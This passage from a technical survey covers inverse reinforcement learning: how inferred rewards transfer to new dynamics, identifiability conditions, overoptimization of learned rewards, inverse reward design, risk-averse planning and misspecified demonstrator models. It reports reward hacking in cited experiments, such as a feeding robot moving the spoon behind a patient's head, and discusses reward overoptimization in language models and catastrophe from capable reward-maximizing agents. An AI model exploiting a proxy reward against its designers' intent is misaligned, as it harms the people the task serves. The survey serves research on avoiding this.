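Arnob built a version of AIRL that uses SAC. This version solved the changed maze, but with very uneven results, and it failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the particular changes to the ant's legs may have favoured the original method, and that researchers need to test other changes to the body before drawing conclusions.

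The choice of training algorithm may explain some of these failures. SAC reuses stored experience from earlier policies, whereas the original AIRL learned only from the current policy's experience. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared SAC with PPO, which also learns only from the current policy's experience. In one group of tests, rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly whether SAC or PPO trained the new policy, while rewards inferred with PPO transferred well with both. The paper recommends inferring the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC.

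Too little training could be another cause. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward took about 4 million steps to learn for the maze task and 9 million for the ant task, and the results were stable after that. For each task, the researchers tested rewards saved at six points in training, and all of them transferred well.

Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, introduced another method that reuses stored experience, and tested it on a similar pair of tasks and on an ant with legs twice as long:

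| Changed environment | Better of two copied policies | AIRL | f-IRL | OPIRL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with two shortened legs | −39.4 | −9.1 | 463.1 | 621.9 | 729.9 |
| Ant with doubled legs | −4.1 | −42.8 | 554.4 | 2,024.1 | 5,419.4 |
| Maze with moved wall | −32.1 | −44.4 | −120.0 | −14.4 | −8.4 |

OPIRL reached 85% of the score obtained with the true reward on the ant with shortened legs, but only 37% on the one with doubled legs, where its results also varied enormously between runs. In the maze, f-IRL did much worse than a copied policy with no retraining, so training on an inferred reward can be worse than not retraining at all. AIRL's poor scores here deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the implementation.

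### Why a second environment helps

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Another is to collect demonstrations of the same goal under different dynamics, which can also work when the goal depends on actions.

Take the junction again. Let x be how much the demonstrator likes choosing left over right for its own sake, and y how much they prefer the goal to the dead end. Suppose they choose as in the maximum entropy model, where the log odds of going left equal the difference in total reward. If the log odds are 1 at the original junction, the demonstrations establish only that

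x + y = 1

The goal reward (x = 0, y = 1) and the advantage reward (x = 1, y = 0) both satisfy this. After the swap, left leads to the dead end, and if the log odds of going left are now −1, then

x − y = −1

Adding the equations gives x = 0 and y = 1, so the demonstrator cares about the goal and not about turning left. More generally, the dynamics determine which shaping terms can be added to a reward without changing the behavior it produces. A wrong reward fits the demonstrations from two environments only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term that is allowed in both. If the environments are different enough, the only such terms are constants.

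Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to prove results of this kind. For a demonstrator who follows a maximum entropy model, they showed that behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to potential-based shaping, and that demonstrators with the same reward but different dynamics can settle the rest. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) worked out when two environments are enough. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities in an environment, and let E be the matrix that copies each state's potential to all the actions available there. The matrix E − γP then turns any set of potentials into a shaping term, apart from its sign. If we put the matrices for the two environments side by side, two environments suffice exactly when

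rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent columns. It falls one short of the total of 2|S| because both environments always allow constant rewards.

Both results assume that the algorithm knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee can fail when the algorithm has only recordings. Suppose that in the junction example's second environment, each action leads to the wrong place 1% of the time instead of always. The equations become x + y = 1 and x + 0.98y = 0.98. They still have only one solution, but subtracting them gives 0.02y = 0.02. If the recordings determine each log odds only to within 0.01, y could be anything from 0 to 2. With fully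 swapped actions, the same errors would leave y between 0.99 and 1.01.

Their own counterexample is more drastic, because the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one. A demonstrator earns a reward of 1 in one of two states, but in both training environments its actions barely affect where it goes. It therefore acts almost at random, and the opposite reward explains this behavior nearly as well as the true one, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment, where actions do affect movement, a policy trained on the opposite reward tends to leave the rewarding state.

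Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a flat space, like a line or a plane, and two spaces that are almost parallel make it hard to locate the point where they cross. Their bound on the regret after transfer is proportional to

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where ε̂ measures how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal under the inferred reward, and θ is the angle between the two spaces after setting aside the constants they share. At 10° the bound is about 66 times larger than at 90°. They also proved that a reward inferred in a single environment transfers approximately to any dynamics that are similar enough.

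One experiment tested whether an inferred reward transfers to new dynamics, using a small grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the researchers collected between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. They then used the inferred reward to train policies for a south wind and for a windless grid where every action moved the agent in a different direction from before. Stronger wind, which made the two training environments more different, improved transfer. The numerical bounds are very loose, however. With four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in the bound for the usual entropy model is 4¹², or about 17 million.

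### Choosing where to demonstrate

A randomly chosen pair of environments may be too similar, and demonstrations take effort to collect. The method of Villin and colleagues therefore picks the dynamics for each new demonstration. In one experiment, it could choose among 100 random mazes of 49 cells, with three goals whose values it had to infer. With 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose, it inferred a reward as good as the one it inferred from 100 demonstrations when it cycled through the mazes in order. This result came from a variant that skips the initial warm-up on which the paper's guarantees depend. The version with the warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to do as well.

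In some of the most useful mazes, walls cut off all three goals. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary cells all had the same reward.

Villin and colleagues also tested how well the results carried over to 1,000 environments that had not been available for demonstrations. The table shows regret, multiplied by 100, in the worst of these environments after 100 demonstrations. The training environments in the "evenly varied" set all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the "unevenly varied" set contained some near-duplicates and some that were very different.

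| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, environments chosen actively without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The last two rows count against Ng and Russell's argument. The researchers trained a new policy on the inferred reward for each new environment and left the cloned policy unchanged, yet the clone did better. The reward in these experiments could assign a separate value to every action in every state, so it was as ambiguous as the reward at the junction. When the demonstrations came from several environments, an inferred reward transferred much better than a clone, although rotation gave only a small advantage in the unevenly varied set.

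These guarantees need three strong assumptions: the designer knows the right features, the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and the demonstrator acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, called the temperature. If the demonstrator does worse than the model assumes, or the temperature is wrong, the bound gains an extra error in proportion to the shortfall. The experiments met all these assumptions because a program generated the demonstrations from the same model, in environments small enough to solve exactly. Even when the assumptions hold, if no available environment reveals some part of the reward, Villin and colleagues prove only that the resulting error is limited. Reducing that error would require a new environment, because more demonstrations in the existing ones won't help.

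### Hand-engineered rewards under the same test

An engineer who writes "1 for being at the goal" has a state-only reward that works at both junctions without demonstrations, a temperature or a rank condition. Hand-engineering has this advantage whenever people can state the goal correctly, as they could for the maze and the running ant.

Reward shaping can remove the advantage. Suppose the engineer speeds up learning by adding 2 for choosing left. After the swap, left earns 2 and right earns 1, so the agent drives into the dead end, again because the reward favors an action that used to be useful. A potential-based term computed from the agent's actual position would not cause this, even if the engineer designed the potential for the old layout. At worst, it would slow learning.

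The delivery vehicle could easily have a more realistic version of this problem. Suppose the company rewards it for starting to brake 2 m before a crossing, because this gives a smooth stop on dry paving. On wet leaves, where the braking distance doubles, the same bonus encourages the vehicle to brake too late. A penalty for entering the crossing would still work there if it were large enough to outweigh the bonus.

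## What inferred rewards do in unfamiliar situations and under strong optimisation

An inferred reward function assigns a reward to every state, including states that neither the demonstrators nor the policy visited during training. The rewards for those states are extrapolated from similar ones, with no data to correct them. Errors in these rewards matter more under stronger optimisation, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, and a high score in an unfamiliar state may be a mistake.

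### Where the corrections stop

Maximum entropy IRL corrects the reward only in states that the demonstrators or the current policy visited, which is why the reward weight for ice kept its starting value. A neural network reward is less predictable in unvisited states, because every update changes parameters that also determine the reward there.

Training lowers the reward in places the policy visited but the demonstrators didn't, even if nothing is wrong with those places. In the pretraining study, Wulfmeier and colleagues learned cost functions for their golf cart that all showed extra obstacles starting about 13 m away, the length of the demonstrations. The planner's routes continued past that distance but the recordings didn't, so the networks learned to treat distant ground as impassable. That error was on the cautious side, whereas errors that make a reward too high are worse because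 they attract the policy.

Suppose the delivery vehicle can choose between familiar routes worth 10 each and unfamiliar ones worth 8. The reward's errors are random and average zero, but their standard deviation is 1 on familiar routes and 2 on unfamiliar ones. With ten routes of each kind, the highest-scoring familiar route scores about 11.5 on average, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 11.1. With a thousand of each, the figures are 13.2 and 14.5, so the vehicle will usually pick an unfamiliar route. The reward is just as accurate, but a wider search is more likely to find its largest errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where a reward that is accurate on average can still lead to large regret.

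### Training a new policy on a finished reward

Older IRL algorithms find the best policy for each candidate reward before updating the reward. Most modern ones, including the adversarial methods, save time by improving the policy only slightly between updates. The reward then only has to guide the current policy's next improvement. For example, early in training the reward might penalise the delivery vehicle for spinning on the spot. Once the policy stops spinning, new recordings contain no spinning, and later updates may erase the penalty. A new policy that starts out by spinning would then receive no penalty for it.

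Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested inferred rewards in *EvIL* on simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 demonstrations per robot. They ran a standard algorithm based on GAIL, kept the final reward, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy for the four-legged ant earned a negative true reward, and those for the other robots stopped improving well before they matched the demonstrator. The environment was the same throughout, so changed dynamics can't explain these failures.

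They then made three main changes to the algorithm. It kept recordings of all earlier policies, trained several policies and discriminators side by side, and occasionally replaced a policy with an untrained one. The table shows the correlation between the inferred and true rewards at the end of training, on states the policies visited:

| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
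| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| With recordings of earlier policies | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With restarted policies | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| EvIL | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| EvIL without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Restarting policies helped most, presumably because an untrained policy makes beginners' mistakes and the reward has to keep penalising them. A larger network didn't help. The correlations can mislead, since potential-based shaping can lower a correlation without changing the best policy. However, new policies trained on the improved reward also did much better.

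A reward can have the right optimal policy and still be slow to learn from. EvIL therefore adds a potential-based term. To find it, EvIL tries 64 candidates in each of 300 generations and favours those that help a new policy learn quickly. This requires 19,200 training runs, most of them partial, and Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that it makes sense only when the simulator needs little compute.

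They also tested transfer by replacing 5% of the robot's actions with random ones or varying the lengths of its limbs. EvIL did best, followed by the improved reward without shaping, then behavioural cloning. These tests don't show how a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward would have performed. In a separate experiment, the evolved shaping also sped up training on the simulator's hand-designed reward, so that benefit isn't specific to inferred rewards.

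### Looking inside a learned reward

Engineers can't read a neural network as they would a three-line reward function, but they can test what it responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the reward, and then checked their guesses with hand-edited images. They had trained the rewards directly on the true reward's values along an expert's path, which is much easier than IRL, where the algorithm never sees those values.

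One of the reward networks Michaud and colleagues examined was for a small grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. The network had instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal block is visible, which works because the agent covers the block on reaching it. When they deleted the block from the image, the reward was still close to 1. With two blocks, the agent got about 0 for reaching one of them, and with many blocks the reward was strongly negative.

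A policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. Standing on a goal scored about 0 and standing anywhere else scored slightly less, so the agent still scored higher by going to a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly in a grid with an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

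In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward mostly depended on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step late, and the reward depended on the ball instead. The next table shows the game scores of policies trained on each reward:

| Game | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
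| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display made the Seaquest reward very noisy, yet the policy trained on it achieved 58% of the true-reward policy's score, up from 41%. The Breakout reward depended on a sensible feature but still produced a policy with less than 40% of the points. Inspecting a reward can therefore reveal that it depends on the wrong thing, but it is a poor guide to how well a policy trained on that reward will do.

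### Features that merely go along with success

The clearest demonstration of a learned reward failing under optimisation comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their rewards were learned from preferences, not demonstrations. A program compared pairs of recordings of a simulated robot, using the true reward to decide which was better, and a neural network learned to predict its choices. The recordings ranged from expert to random behaviour. With 52,326 comparisons, the network predicted new choices very accurately, but the policies trained on it did badly:

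| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning successfully optimised the learned reward in these experiments. On all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the successful policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, for example, the scores were 277 and 124.

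In most recordings of the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back usually brought it closer. The network learned to reward moving the spoon back instead of reducing its distance from the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun faster than it had in any recording, because fast movement had been slightly more common in good recordings.

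Noise in the preferences made the policies worse even when the reward network's accuracy on new comparisons stayed the same or improved. Hiding some relevant information from the reward network did more damage, cutting the success rate from 97% to 4% in one version of the feeding task. A policy with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time when it was trained on the true reward, which the simulator could compute from complete information. For itch-scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem, but performance improved dramatically with one added hand-designed input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratch.

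An IRL algorithm that can run its policy in the environment has some protection against this problem. If the policy starts spinning, the recordings of it differ from the demonstrations, and the next update lowers the reward for spinning. That protection ends when someone freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it, and an algorithm that works only from recordings never has it. Demonstrations also usually contain fewer failures than the recordings that Tien and colleagues used, so they may provide even less information about what to avoid.

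The simulator's designers wrote the true reward in these tasks as a formula. If an engineer writes "distance from the mouth", that measure stays correct even behind the patient's head, where there is no data. This is an advantage of hand-engineering, but it depends on the engineer knowing the right formula. An engineer could also write the signed difference by mistake.

### Low average error, high regret

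Fluri and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's true reward is 0.8 for each step on the street and 0 for each step on a frozen canal, and that 99.9% of the steps in the training data are on the street. A learned reward that is correct on the street but gives 1 on the canal has an average error of only 0.001 on this data. The best policy for this learned reward stays on the canal, where it earns 0.8 less true reward per step than it would on the street.

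Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a bad policy's states and actions make up less than a share ε of the training data. A reward function can then give that policy the maximum reward at every step, making it optimal, and still have an average error below ε on that data. Large environments almost always meet this condition. For example, if there are a thousand bad routes with no steps in common, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of the data.

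Better coverage does guarantee a limit on regret, but a useful limit can require a very small average error. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means that no single error exceeds ε/p, and the regret per step can't exceed 2ε/p. With p = 0.001, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 per step requires an average error below 0.00005. These are worst-case limits. A bad reward can have a low average error, but training won't necessarily produce one, and a network that extrapolates well may do much better.

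Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the same problem relative to a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward exploitation occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. Their definition covers written rewards as well as learned ones, since engineers also tend to have typical behaviour in mind when they write a reward. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while people drive normally, but it stopped being one when the cars in Pan and colleagues' simulation parked on the slip road.

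Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for time spent in states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, the result is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Language-model developers already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares the probabilities of actions. It could miss the problem in the vehicle example, because driving straight ahead is a normal action even after the unusual turn onto the canal.

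Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how much time each policy spends in each situation, using a measure called the χ² divergence. For each situation, it divides the square of the new policy's share of time by the base policy's share, then adds up the results and subtracts 1. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time on the canal, a policy that spends 10% there has a divergence of about 9.8, and one that spends all its time there has a divergence of 999. Penalising this divergence led to better true reward than the usual penalty in all four of their realistic test settings. However, it discourages every departure from the base policy, including a switch to a better route.

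*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses geometry to explain why stronger optimisation doesn't always do harm. At first, a policy can move in a direction that improves both the learned and the true reward. Eventually it reaches the limit of what the environment allows and has to turn. If the angle between the two rewards is large enough, the turn takes it away from the true optimum. Such a turn is more likely with more optimisation and less likely when the rewards differ less.

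Recent work on language models is consistent with this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that the spurious part can dominate as optimisation gets stronger. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), perfectly accurate rewards were sometimes worse for training than less accurate ones, because they gave the model's answers nearly equal scores and so left it little to learn from. Even so, training on an imperfect reward for long enough could lower the true reward.

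Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They give conditions under which almost any such reward leads to disaster unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under these conditions, because causing a disaster takes competence. The argument applies equally to rewards written in code and rewards learned from data, so inferring a reward does not avoid the problem. It does not cover a policy trained only to imitate people's actions. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a very capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would do far more damage than one that does nothing useful. This seems plausible for a superintelligent agent but much less so for a grocery robot.

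### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from a hand-engineered reward but doesn't take it literally. It assumes that the designer chose the reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the weights the designer really wants. The probability of writing w̃ is then

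P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the true reward that this robot would earn. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem turns this into a distribution over what the designer wants:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so calculating it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each one. One approximation is to work out how the robot would behave under the reward the designer actually wrote, pretend that someone had demonstrated this behaviour β times, and use maximum entropy IRL to infer a reward from those demonstrations.

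The main experiment uses a grid of dirt, grass and a target. The designer wants the robot to reach the target quickly and keep off the grass, but has forgotten about lava. The training environment contains no lava, so the distribution for the weight on lava is the prior, as it was for ice in Bayesian IRL. The robot then plans for the worst case among weights sampled from the distribution. Some of these weights penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

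In the test environment, 5% of the cells were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through them, while one using inverse reward design mostly avoided them. When two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for lava, the robot using inverse reward design successfully avoided it by heading for a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per cell. Inverse reward design still helped, but every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

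Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan has the best worst case. If the point of comparison is the starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In these experiments, using the typical feature totals from training worked best, probably because the test environment was so similar to the training environment.

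The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method also fails if none of its candidate rewards is close to the true one, and it requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind. The experimenters used a program, not working designers, to produce the written rewards, so it remains unclear how well the model of the designer fits real designers.

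### Planning for the worst tenth

Planning for the worst case can be far too cautious, while planning for the average ignores the risk. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, a method that lets the user choose how to balance the two. BROIL needs a distribution over rewards, which can come from Bayesian IRL or inverse reward design.

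Suppose the vehicle can take route A across some grass or route B around it. There is a 90% probability that the grass is an ordinary lawn and a 10% probability that it is a memorial garden. Route A gives a reward of 10 if the grass is a lawn and −40 if it is a memorial garden. Route B gives a reward of 4 either way.

| | Average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 | −40 |
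| Route B | 4 | 4 |

The average favours route A and the worst tenth favours route B. The average over the worst part of a distribution is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and BROIL maximises a mixture of it and the overall average:

λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR

For route A this is 5λ − 40(1 − λ), which exceeds 4 only when λ is above 44/45, or about 0.98. The vehicle would therefore cross the grass only if the user cared almost entirely about the average.

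In one experiment, the task was to decide when to replace parts in a factory's ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. With λ = 1 the policy never replaced anything, while with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Values in between slightly reduced average performance but greatly improved the worst cases.

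In another experiment, the most cautious policy depended on how the user measured a bad outcome. The only demonstration crossed white cells and never red ones, so the penalty for entering a red cell was uncertain. When BROIL measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red cells completely. When it measured the return alone, the most cautious policy took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a high penalty and the longer route had more of them.

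BROIL did better than maximum entropy IRL and an older worst-case method, both on average and in the worst cases. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised, which favours BROIL. They also say the method can't guarantee safety. If none of the candidate rewards has a feature for trailing cables, the worst tenth won't reflect the risk of tripping over one.

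The approach lowers average reward and also requires the computation of Bayesian IRL. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended it to reinforcement learning, using a faster method that infers the reward distribution from preferences between demonstrations. It reports large improvements over other imitation methods when few demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

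### Constraints and questions

If the company knows that the grass is a memorial garden, an engineer can forbid crossing it, and no error in the reward, however large, will make crossing worthwhile. The hand-written safety check in the Las Vegas tests worked this way. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, though, constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. A long list of prohibitions may also leave the vehicle with no permitted route.

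Asking people is more flexible. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop. If the demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances, the demonstrator may not care about the distance or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The method compares each feature's variation across the demonstrations with its variation in simulations where a demonstrator does or doesn't attend to it. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for more demonstrations. It infers the reward mainly from the new demonstrations for that feature and from the original ones for the rest.

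In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot in three ways. The figures show how much their new demonstrations changed the true reward earned by the motions that the inferred reward ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards:

| What the robot did before asking | Change |
|---|---|
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
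| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The improvement is statistically significant but small, and it came largely from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the result by −0.017, similar to the change from the other demonstrations. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanation may therefore help mainly by giving the algorithm information about what the person was attending to. The robot also always named the right feature in this study, because the researchers had chosen it.

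Targeted questions take time to answer, and participants didn't find answering them any less work than giving unguided demonstrations. Five of the twelve preferred the explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The robot can only ask about features already on its list. Merker and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant features from that list, but a delivery vehicle with no feature for cables would still never ask about them.

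## What happens when demonstrators do not behave as the algorithm assumes

Every IRL algorithm relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how a demonstrator's actions follow from their reward function. People forget things, misjudge distances and act on old information. If the model leaves out these errors, the algorithm may treat them as preferences, and more recordings of the same errors won't correct the inferred reward.

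### Three models of a demonstrator

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three models of demonstrator behavior behind most IRL algorithms. Under optimality, one of these models, the demonstrator always picks an action with the highest expected return. Each recorded action then rules out every reward function under which a different action would have been better.

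Boltzmann rationality, the model used in Bayesian IRL, allows for mistakes. An action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is its expected return and β is the demonstrator's reliability (α in the Bayesian formula). Suppose β is 1 and a driver takes the longer of two routes. This choice has a probability of 4.7% under a reward function that makes the short route worth 3 more, and 50% under one that values the routes equally. One such trip shifts the odds toward the second reward function by a factor of about 10, and three trips shift them by a factor of more than 1,000. Because the model treats mistakes as independent, a repeated mistake quickly looks like strong evidence of a preference.

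The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))]

H is the entropy of the choice at each step and α is its weight. A demonstrator who fits this causal entropy model prefers to have several good options later. Suppose turning left leads to a route worth 10.5, while turning right leads to a square with three exits worth 10 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver turns left 62% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, a driver who fits the causal entropy model turns right 65% of the time, although the left route is worth more. The same recordings can therefore support different rewards under different models.

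### A road the drivers think is closed

Suppose the delivery company's remote drivers can reach a customer by a 100 m route along Mill Street or a 160 m detour over the same kind of paving. The council closed Mill Street for repairs and reopened it last week. All the drivers want short trips, but 90% of them haven't heard that the street is open again, so they take the detour.

The algorithm's map correctly shows Mill Street as open. If its only feature is metres driven, with weight w, either of the two noisy models gives

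160w − 100w = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

so w is about +0.037. The algorithm has inferred that drivers enjoy every metre, and a vehicle trained on this reward will take the longest route it can find. With more features, the error would be harder to notice. If the detour ran along a river, for instance, the algorithm might infer that drivers like rivers.

An algorithm that accounted for the drivers' beliefs would infer a different preference. Nine in ten thought they had no choice, so their detours are not evidence of how they felt about distance. Only the drivers who knew both roads were open revealed a preference, and they chose the short one.

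### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors

An algorithm could try to infer the drivers' beliefs and biases along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns that reward function into a policy, including any biases and false beliefs. Each row of this table could describe the same driver:

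| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Short trips | Plans well, but thinks Mill Street is closed |
| Long trips | Reverses this goal, then plans as in the first row |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |

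All five rows predict the same action in every situation, so no further observation of the driver could distinguish them. A second environment doesn't help here, although it can reduce the ambiguity that remains with a perfect demonstrator. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce that behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they show that this doesn't help either:

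1. Take the simplest pair that explains the driver's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the driver's policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
2. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three rows of the table. For example, the reward function in the third row gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
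3. Those three absurd explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation possible.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes two minus signs, so wanting long trips is about as simple as wanting short ones.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of each of a person's biases. This step is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as disagreement between people and cultures about what counts as rational. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

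The result doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or copy the driver, because every row of the table gives the same prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, makes the similar point that if two scientific theories always agree in their predictions, either will do for prediction. The differences between rows matter when a company wants its vehicle to do better than the drivers. A vehicle that knows Mill Street is open should use it if the drivers want short trips and avoid it if they want long ones.

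### Ways round the impossibility result

People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Most of us, for example, would conclude that the drivers hadn't heard about the road. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. Designers could build such assumptions into an algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an algorithm can't infer preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it doesn't establish how much the algorithm has to assume, and a little might be enough.

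Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging from his confidence that he has an even better hand. These goals are opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could reveal which estimate she uses, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. The delivery company can more easily ask its drivers, or check whether anyone sent them the notice about Mill Street. Asking them still means assuming that they know their own reasons and answer honestly.

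Another approach is to learn the link between behaviour and reward from examples in which both are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 recordings of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. Given recordings from a new task, the network predicts the reward of any state. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 is no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 is at the goal. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

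The method can learn to undo a consistent error. In a simpler task, the resulting policies were still nearly optimal when the demonstrator followed a fixed rule that always made it reach for the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and a suitable network, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it receives. But the new demonstrators have to behave like those in the training examples. A network trained on drivers with up-to-date maps wouldn't have learned how to interpret the detours round Mill Street.

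The network also needs correct rewards for its training tasks, which in these experiments came from the simulator's hand-written formulas. The amount of training data can matter a great deal. On the pick-and-place task, with a demonstrator who circled the wrong position, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the network had only 80 training tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labels missed regions that a policy might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

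### Which mistakes are harmless

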